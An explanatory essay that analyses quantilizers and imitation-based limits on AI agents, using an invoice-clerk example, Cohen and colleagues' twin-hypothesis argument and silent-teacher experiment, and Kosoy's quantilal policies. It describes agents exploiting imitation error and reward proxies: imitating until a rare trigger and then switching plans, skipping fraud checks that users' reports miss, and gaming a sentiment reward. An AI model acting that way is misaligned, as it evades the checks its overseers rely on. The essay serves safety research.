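An employer would also struggle to show that ε is small enough. If the clerk were perfectly consistent, 30,000 held-back invoices without one wrong action would show with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most one in a million. If the clerk varies, the log loss on held-back recordings includes both her unpredictability and the model's error. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) points out that the difference between two models' losses shows which is closer to the expert, but one model's loss doesn't show how close it is.

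### A better bound, if the model can represent the clerk

Log loss offers a way around Tε. Foster and colleagues prove that if the model can represent the clerk, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's whole runs and hers is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

η² = 2(K + ln(1/δ))/N,

where K is the logarithm of the number of policies the model can represent and N is the number of recordings. This holds for a clerk who varies. Two distributions this close can't differ much in how often they lead to ruin, and the definition of the distance gives

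m ≤ (√h + η)².

In the earlier model with K = 16.3, 95 per cent confidence and a clerk who causes ruin once in a million tasks, the imitator's expected cost is at most 0.004 with 10,000 recordings. The limit for a whole-task quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 0.4, and reducing the quantilizer's limit to 0.01 takes about 480,000 recordings.

These figures are demanding but not absurd. However, no model represents a person exactly. In the earlier example based on Rohatgi and colleagues' result, training produced a policy at a squared distance of 0.01 from the clerk on a task of 100 steps. The limit for q = 0.01 is then 1.02, which is above 1, so the bound again rules nothing out.

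### Selecting at every step

For a per-action quantilizer, (1/q)^T replaces 1/q:

expected cost ≤ (1/q)^T × (h + Tε).

With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the error term is 0.001 for a task of one step, 0.02 for two, 0.3 for three and 4 for four. The bound is therefore vacuous for tasks of four or more steps. A more careful count helps a little, because an error at step 2 has passed through only two selections and needs a factor of (1/q)². Summing over the steps this way gives 0.111 for three steps and 1.111 for four, so the bound is still vacuous at four steps.

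The table uses the simpler formula and a clerk who causes ruin once in a million tasks.

| q | Steps until the bound is empty, perfect copy | Steps until the bound is empty, ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 132 | 51 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 338 |

An error rate of one in 10,000 would be excellent for an office assistant, but it reduces by three-quarters the number of steps over which the most lenient quantilizer in the table has a meaningful bound.

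### Screens the test hardly covers

Since ε covers only the clerk's states, a low ε is poor evidence that the imitator behaves well where the quantilizer goes.

Suppose the accounting software has a screen for overriding the payment limit. The clerk reaches it by taking three shortcuts in a row, each taken one time in ten, so she sees it in one task out of 1,000. She always cancels, but the imitator overrides the limit 10 per cent of the time. On a task of 100 steps, this flaw adds only one in a million to ε. A test on 1,000 held-back invoices would miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

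If the shortcuts and the override are the fastest options, a per-action quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes all three shortcuts and overrides the limit on every invoice. The imitator alone does this on one invoice in 10,000, and a whole-task quantilizer with the same q does it on at most one in 1,000.

### An empty bound is not a demonstrated harm

A limit of 1 or more means only that the argument gives no guarantee. What happens depends on which errors the imitator makes and how the runs containing them score. Suppose it errs in 1 per cent of runs and a whole-task quantilizer with q = 0.01 ranks runs by speed.

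| The imitator's error | Effect on speed | Share of the quantilizer's runs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the invoice unfinished | scores lowest | 0% |
| Files the invoice in the wrong folder | none | 1% |
| Skips the fraud check | scores highest | 100% |

The bound guarantees nothing useful in any of the three cases. In the first, selection removes the error, and the quantilizer is safer than the imitator it samples from. Many ordinary slips, such as opening the wrong supplier's record, are probably like this because they waste time. The third case is the dangerous one, and harder selection makes it more likely to matter. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an extreme version, in which a model of human text role-plays a deceptive AI that pretends to be a capable and good person.

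### Why a cautious imitator leaves room for inhuman actions

Cohen and colleagues give a reason to expect errors of the third kind. They study an agent that maximises a reward while staying close to an imitator. Closeness is measured by *KL divergence*, the average, over the agent's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

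They call quantilization a closely related approach. A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as its base does, so its KL divergence from the base is at most ln(1/q), or 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. A KL limit is looser because it caps only the average log of this probability ratio. An agent can raise a one-in-a-million action to 1 per cent, a ratio of 10,000, with a divergence of 0.08 nats.

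The first difficulty is that training controls the divergence in the wrong direction. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), for example, proves that cloning makes the divergence of the expert from the clone small over whole trajectories. This divergence is large if the clone gives too little probability to what the expert does, but it hardly changes if the clone gives a little probability to something the expert never does. If the clone gives such an action a probability of 0.1 per cent, this divergence rises by only 0.001 nats, while the divergence of the clone from the expert is infinite. Cohen and colleagues use a similar example to show that an agent can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the human, while the divergence of the agent from the human is infinite.

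Their main argument concerns a Bayesian imitator, which keeps many hypotheses about how the demonstrator, here the clerk, acts. It weights each hypothesis by its initial plausibility and by how well it has predicted her actions, then averages their predictions. For any hypothesis that has predicted the clerk well, there is another that makes identical predictions until something unprecedented happens, such as the first invoice numbered 100,000, and from then on predicts whatever maximises the reward. No recording made before that invoice can distinguish the two, so their relative weights don't change.

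Each extra bit of length halves a computer program's initial weight, so if the twin's program needs b extra bits, the twins together hold at least about 2^−b of the total weight. Once the event has happened, the imitator must give the reward-maximising plan at least that much probability. With b = 20, this is about one in a million, and switching to the plan adds at most 14 nats to the agent's KL divergence from the imitator. This limit doesn't depend on how long the plan runs, because the agent's own actions count as evidence for the twins as it follows the plan, and the imitator then gives the plan's next steps a higher probability.

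More recordings help very little. They cover some of the simple events, but there is always another that hasn't happened yet, and the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can imitate the clerk until that event happens and save its KL budget for changing its behavior then.

The proof relies on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of prediction that no computer can carry out. It also assumes that the agent can find the reward-maximising plan, and the result matters for safety only if that plan is harmful. The size of b also matters. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part of b small, but that part includes a search procedure, and even a few lines of code take hundreds of bits. A whole-task quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise a probability by a factor of at most 100, or less than 7 bits. If b is 20, the quantilizer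 follows the plan in at most one of every 10,000 runs on average. The theorem is therefore a much stronger objection to a generous KL budget over an agent's lifetime than to a strict whole-task quantilizer.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the teacher's side. The reward was an automatic sentiment classifier's score for how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the trained teacher's total divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 nats. The researchers built this limit into the network because a fixed penalty had failed to restrain agents once they found a sufficiently rewarding strategy.

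The teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward. Silence is also easy to maintain, because after several empty turns a language model predicts another. The agents used much of their budget on the first few empty turns and little on later ones. Agents with a budget of 20 nats also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Agents with 10 nats stayed silent only some of the time.

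Another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the less optimised teacher.

| Comparison | Less optimised teacher judged better | Less optimised teacher judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

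The researchers then doubled the conversation length but kept the total budget the same, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty turns stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence at each step is small.

A per-action quantilizer could fall into the same kind of pattern. Suppose the clerk never leaves the reason field blank. The imitator leaves it blank with a probability of 0.1 per cent at each opportunity, rising to 90 per cent once the history contains a blank. Over 100 opportunities, the imitator starts leaving blanks in 9.5 per cent of runs. If blanks score highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 starts doing so in 63 per cent of runs, and then never fills in the field again.

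Whether the experiment shows an agent exploiting imitation error depends on how often real teachers are silent. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the model does in one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent moved further from people than from the model. That seems likely, but they judged how rare such conversations are rather than counting them.

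The 20-nat result is weaker evidence, because that budget would let an agent always do what people do once in 485 million conversations, so even a perfect copy might not have prevented the silence. The experiment also included only three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it learned to earn much less reward than the others. They didn't try a budget near the 2.3 nats of a quantilizer with q = 0.1. They also say the results don't test the claim that reward-maximising plans tend to be simple.

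### Replies and related tests

In a LessWrong discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that limiting an AI to what a person would do stops working when the task is beyond people. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. A third compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that a classifier misreads them, and suggested checking whether a summary of the whole conversation looks normal, in addition to checking each token.

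In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), agents trained on an ordinary learned reward did much better with a KL penalty than without one, so a penalty for diverging from an imperfect base can still help. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, with a few rare outcomes enormously overrated. An agent can then greatly increase its learned reward through a rare action while diverging very little from the base. This can happen even if the base imitates people perfectly.

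*Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared limits on action probabilities with limits on the states an agent visits. Limiting the states gave consistently better results in five environments, as one would expect if the main danger is the states that actions lead to. But *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested whether a penalty on visited states could rank a good policy above both a cautious one and one that exploited the reward. In nine of 16 combinations of small grid world, policy type and penalty, no penalty weight produced that ranking in any of ten training runs. Both studies measure distance from the base policy, so they don't show how much extra harm comes from a base policy that imitates people badly.

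### An imitator that asks

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). This imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator what to do.

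On the mismatched invoice, three hypotheses about the clerk might look like this.

| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve as it stands | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Change the amount | 12% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Ask a colleague | 36% | 40% | 35% | 35% |
| Return it to the supplier | 50% | 48% | 45% | 45% |
| Ask the clerk what to do | | | | 10% |

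If the true description of the clerk is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she does, so a quantilizer's cap of 1/q relative to the imitator also holds relative to her. For runs completed without asking, the error term disappears and the whole-task limit returns to h/q. Selecting action by action still brings in the factor of (1/q)^T. The imitator may also omit actions she takes, such as the 2 per cent of approvals in the example.

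Requests for help become rarer over time, but nobody knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A set of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) uses several models in a similar way. Its algorithm draws an output from the average of their distributions, is more likely to accept it if even the models that give it the lowest probabilities still give it a fair one, and abstains after a fixed number of rejections. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on a set of models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every important hypothesis. Models trained on the same clerk's recordings could all make the same mistake on a screen she never reached, and because they agreed, she would not be asked for help.

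## Can a long task be given a bound that is still useful?

Selecting once among complete policies keeps the limit on harm at 1/q for a task of any length. But an engineer has to simulate whole tasks to do this, and when the task involves many unrelated decisions, the selected policy does barely better than the clerk. Several other proposals let the assistant choose as it goes along while still limiting the harm over the whole task.

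### Splitting one allowance

Because the ratios at each step multiply, an employer can fix the overall factor in advance. As in the earlier example of 100 games, an overall factor of 10 across 100 actions means a factor of 1.023 at each step, or q = 0.977, so the quantilizer discards only the worst 2.3 per cent of the clerk's actions. With the same overall factor across 1,000 actions, it discards the worst 0.23 per cent. On the mismatched invoice, a q of 0.977 raises the chance of approval from 2 to 2.05 per cent and lowers the chance of returning the invoice from 50 to 48.8 per cent.

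In exchange, the tenfold limit holds whatever the costs are and whenever they occur. It also remains useful with some imitation error. With ε = 0.0001, the limit for 100 actions is 10 × (h + 0.01), or about 0.1 if the clerk herself is almost harmless. With the same imitator, selecting with q = 0.1 at every step gave an uninformative bound after four actions.

The factors can differ between steps. The limit holds as long as the factors along any one run multiply to no more than 10, so an engineer can allow larger factors at the steps that matter more. The table shows the gain in total score over 100 steps, in standard deviations of an ordinary step's score, if scores are independent and normally distributed. In the last column, one step's scores have ten times the spread of the others, and the quantilizer always includes that step.

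| How the factor of 10 is spent | All steps alike | One step matters more |
|---|---|---|
| All on one step | 1.75 | 17.5 |
| Equally on ten steps | 3.6 | 6.8 |
| Equally on all 100 steps | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Once, on whole sequences | 17.5 | 24.8 |

When all steps are alike, light selection at every step works better than heavy selection at one, because avoiding the worst few per cent of actions matters most. When one choice matters far more than the others, such as which procedure to follow for the whole invoice, applying all the selection to that choice achieves about 70 per cent of the gain from whole-sequence selection.

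The assistant can also track how much of the factor of 10 it has used and decide as it goes, so nobody has to know T beforehand. Once it has used the whole factor, it has to go back to plain imitation.

The allowance has an equivalent in KL divergence, which adds across steps, whereas ratios multiply. Each step allows ln(1.023), or 0.023 nats, so 100 steps allow 2.3 nats, the natural logarithm of 10. To secure the tenfold limit, the employer has to cap the ratios themselves and not just the total divergence, because an agent limited only to a total of 2.3 nats can raise the chance of a disaster from one in a million to about one in five.

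### Limiting visits to states

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed limiting how much more often an agent visits any state than the human does. Her *quantilal policy* applies to a finite Markov decision process (MDP), a task with finitely many states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Each state has a known score and an unknown, nonnegative penalty. A run's total penalty is the sum of the penalties of the states it visits, with later steps discounted. The engineer assumes only that the human's average penalty is at most 1. An imaginary adversary then sets the penalties to hurt the agent as much as that assumption allows.

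As before, d(π)(s) is the share of its steps that a policy π spends in state s, here with the same discounting, and π* is the clerk's policy. Let W be the largest value of d(π)(s)/d(π*)(s) over all states. Then

average penalty under π = Σ d(π)(s)P(s) ≤ W × Σ d(π*)(s)P(s) ≤ W.

The adversary can reach this limit by putting the whole penalty on the state where the ratio is largest. The quantilal policy is the one that maximises

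average score − η × W,

where η sets how much score one unit of penalty is worth. A natural choice for η is the average amount by which the score overrates the states the clerk visits. The maximised quantity is then a guaranteed minimum for the agent's true performance, much like Carey's guarantee with W in place of 1/q. If η is 0.01, a perfect imitator with an average score of 0.70 has a guaranteed minimum of 0.69. A policy with W = 10 improves on that only if its average score is above 0.79.

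The earlier payment-override example shows how this differs from selecting at every step. The clerk reaches the override screen by taking three shortcuts in a row, each of which she takes one time in ten. Assume that missing a shortcut puts her back on the ordinary route, and that the employer caps W at 10.

| Screen | Clerk | Selecting at every step, q = 0.1 | Visits capped at ten times hers |
|---|---|---|---|
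| After one shortcut | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| After two shortcuts | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| After three shortcuts (override) | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

The capped policy always takes the first shortcut and then behaves like the clerk. If costs add up over states, the cap reduces performance only slightly. In a series of unrelated games, the policy can choose from the top tenth and gain the full 1.75 standard deviations in every game.

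Kosoy proved that an algorithm can use linear programming to find a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning the computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the task's description. The unknowns are the shares of time the agent spends in each state taking each action. The average score is a weighted sum of those shares, and the cap on visits is a set of linear inequalities. Linear equations ensure that the agent enters each state only as often as its earlier actions lead there. If the discount is geometric, the resulting policy needs to depend only on the current state, though unlike an ordinary optimal policy it usually has to choose actions at random.

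The assumption about costs is stricter than it looks. If a state is just the current screen, the clerk sees each "check skipped" screen on one invoice in ten, so a cap of 10 lets the assistant skip all nine checks on every invoice. To prevent that, the state has to record the skips. Counting them takes only ten values, but an employer who doesn't know which combinations are dangerous has to record which checks were skipped, which takes 512 values. A hundred yes-or-no choices give about 10^30 combinations, too many for any polynomial-time algorithm to help. Once every state contains the full history, capping visits to states is the same as capping whole trajectories.

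The algorithm also assumes the clerk's visit frequencies are known. Suppose she reaches a dangerous screen in one task out of 100,000, and an imitator drifts there in one out of 100. If the engineer estimates the frequencies by running the imitator, a cap of 10 allows the assistant to visit the screen in one task out of ten, which is 10,000 times the clerk's rate. State drift therefore loosens the limit most on the screens she would least want the assistant to visit.

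Counting visits in her recordings avoids this error because it needs no model of her actions. But there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 10,000 recordings includes that screen. The estimated frequency is then zero, so the cap is zero visits. No policy can meet that cap if a software fault sometimes opens the screen by itself. If the screen appears once in the recordings, the estimate is ten times too high.

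The engineer must also know how likely each action is to lead to each next state, but nobody has a model of the suppliers and colleagues that gives these probabilities. Kosoy left the problem of learning them during the task to future work.

### Letting the user judge each interval

Kosoy has also proposed selecting over short intervals and having the user judge the result of each one. The aim is to satisfy what she calls the *Hippocratic principle*, that an AI shouldn't leave the user worse off, in expectation and by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had carried on alone. The assistant and the clerk share a keyboard, and at each step the assistant either acts or leaves the action to the clerk. The clerk regularly reports how likely she is to have succeeded or failed by various future times if she gets no more help. The assistant learns from watching her what she tends to do and how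 she later rates the results.

*My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* illustrates the method with a user who is 99 per cent confident of not failing within the next hour. The assistant draws five courses of action for that hour from its model of her and follows the one it expects to lead to the most hopeful report at the end. If she is well calibrated, she would fail at most 1 per cent of the time acting on her own, so the chosen course fails at most 5 per cent of the time. Manipulating her or tampering with her report counts as failure, so the 5 per cent limit covers that too. The assistant takes over only if it can show that the likely improvement outweighs the added risk. After an hour, the process starts again.

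The interval has to be short because people want help with tasks they would probably fail at alone. If the user's chance of eventually failing is 80 per cent, a limit of five times that chance is useless because it exceeds 100 per cent. The same limit is useful over an hour in which the user has a 1 per cent chance of failing, since it comes to 5 per cent.

In the discussion of the proposal, one reader objected that repeating a quantilizer gives a much worse bound than applying it once to the whole repeated game. He imagined an AI with an extreme long-term goal that chooses each short stretch of actions for how well it serves that goal. Every stretch would look acceptable to people, but the AI would still reach its goal. Kosoy replied that her assistant has no such goal, because it selects actions in each interval only to optimize the user's evaluation at the end of that interval. The reader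 agreed he had misunderstood, but added that the scheme relies heavily on those evaluations.

Her reply works because the guarantee is about expected success. Suppose the user puts her chance of eventual success at 30 per cent, and an hour of the assistant's work has a 5 per cent risk of disaster but otherwise raises her estimate to 40 per cent. The expected chance of success is then 38 per cent. Another hour at the same risk is worthwhile only if, barring disaster, it raises her estimate above 42 per cent. Each hour must offer a better expected chance of success than handing control back at that moment, so expected success never falls, however many hours follow. Eight such hours would carry a 34 per cent chance of disaster, compared with about 8 per cent if she worked alone, but the guarantee would allow them only if the gains were large enough to make up for the added risk.

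The likelihood ratios still multiply, however. After eight choices of the best of five, a course of action can be up to 5^8, or about 390,000, times as likely as it would be with the user alone. The bound therefore gives almost no protection against a harm that doesn't show in the user's reports. If the assistant skips one fraud check in each of nine intervals, it will count nine small savings of time as progress unless the clerk notices the pattern and lowers her estimate. This bound covers only harms the user would recognise, unlike the one-decision bound, which covered even those nobody had thought of.

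It is still disputed how far users' judgements can support this. The same reader pointed out that chess programs are so much better than people that people may misjudge many of the moves both rate highly. Kosoy answered that a user can have good reason to trust a move without understanding it, for instance if she knows it came from an exhaustive search. Kosoy expects an assistant of this kind to play much better than its user but worse than an unconstrained program. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* accepts that the system would be safe if its predictions were accurate enough, but doubts that anyone can prove such accuracy for a very capable AI without directly addressing the possibility that the AI is pursuing aims of its own.

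State drift also affects the scheme, because every interval after the first begins in a state that earlier selections helped to create. Both the assistant's model of the user and the user's own estimates therefore have to stay reliable in situations she might never have reached. The proof depends on a known limit on how wrong the model can be. If the model's errors over an hour add 1 per cent to the chance of disaster, the limit on that chance for the best of five rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

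### Handing control back

A simpler safeguard is to return the work to familiar states at regular intervals. Suppose the assistant selects five actions with q = 0.5, then the clerk takes over until the invoice is back on her usual path. For any harm that begins and ends within one interval, the factor is 2^5, or 32, even over 20 intervals. Without the resets, the factor for 100 selected actions could be as high as about 10^30.

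That calculation assumes that the reset restores everything that matters. Closing a form or returning to the home screen restores only what the assistant sees. If the assistant has just paid ten suppliers a month early, the home screen looks the same as before, but the firm still can't meet its payroll on Friday. A reset also can't recall an email that a supplier has read. For harms that build up across intervals, the factors continue to multiply through every reset.

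*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* calls an irreversibly bad action a *trap*. Kosoy defines a trap more strictly, as a state after which the agent can never again approach the best possible average score. Most known guarantees for reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the learner can keep starting again. An employer can let the learner start again in a test copy of the software, but not after a real payment has left the bank.

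In another of Kosoy's proposals, the AI lets a person make the decisions at first and gradually takes over, taking only actions it is fairly confident the person could take in that state. The theory assumes that the person avoids traps and sometimes acts optimally. This is reasonable for a clerk working on a familiar screen, but less so when she takes over an invoice after the assistant has taken 50 unusual steps, because she may not be able to see which checks it skipped.

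Handovers also take up her time. At one minute each, 20 handovers add 20 minutes to an invoice, which may be longer than she would need to process it herself. A queue of held payments that she reviews once a day, with a count of skipped checks beside each one, would make more sense. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) proposes another option, an imitator that stops by itself when policies that fit the recordings equally well disagree about the next action.

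### Correcting the imitator where the quantilizer goes

DAgger trains the imitator on what the clerk would do in the states the imitator reaches, but a quantilizer that samples from the imitator reaches different states. An engineer could instead run the quantilizer, ask the clerk what to do in the states it reaches, and retrain the imitator on the answers.

Each retraining then changes which screens the quantilizer reaches. Suppose that on some screen the imitator gives the fastest option a probability of 10 per cent, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 always takes it. The clerk marks it as wrong, and retraining cuts the probability to 1 per cent. The quantilizer now takes it only 10 per cent of the time and otherwise takes the next-fastest options, which may lead to screens she hasn't yet been asked about. The quantilizer's probability of taking the fastest option has fallen by 90 percentage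 points because the imitator's fell by 9. In general, selection can magnify a change in the imitator's probabilities by a factor of up to 1/q at each step.

DAgger's regret argument allows for this, since it holds whatever states come up in each round. With the usual caveat about neural networks, enough rounds can make the imitator accurate, on average, in the states that each round's quantilizer reached. Let ε′ be the average total variation distance between the imitator and the clerk in those states. If the scores stay fixed and a whole task can lose at most 1, a run differs from that of a quantilizer with a perfect copy with probability at most Tε′/q. Therefore

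expected cost ≤ (1/q)^T × h + Tε′/q.

With an allowance of 10 split over 100 actions and ε′ = 0.0001, this gives 10h + 0.01. The error term is a tenth of the earlier one because the error at each step is no longer amplified by selection at all the others. Corrections don't reduce the first term, which is still 10^100 × h if q = 0.1 at every step.

The clerk's answers can't establish that ε′ is this small. If she always gave the same answer on the same screen, the engineer would need about 30,000 answers with no disagreements to be 95 per cent confident that ε′ is at most 0.0001. At ten seconds each, that would take 83 hours of her time, and the engineer would have to test again after the next retraining because the states would change. If her choices vary, the engineer learns as little about her rare actions from one answer per screen as in ordinary DAgger, and can seldom get a second answer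 because the quantilizer rarely returns to exactly the same state.

The clerk who hurries through one invoice in ten tends to describe her best practice, which also changes what the bound refers to. If someone shows her an invoice with eight checks skipped, she will probably say she would go back and do them, but when she has skipped eight herself, she skips the ninth. Any tenfold limit for an imitator trained on her answers would therefore be relative to what she says she would do rather than what she does.
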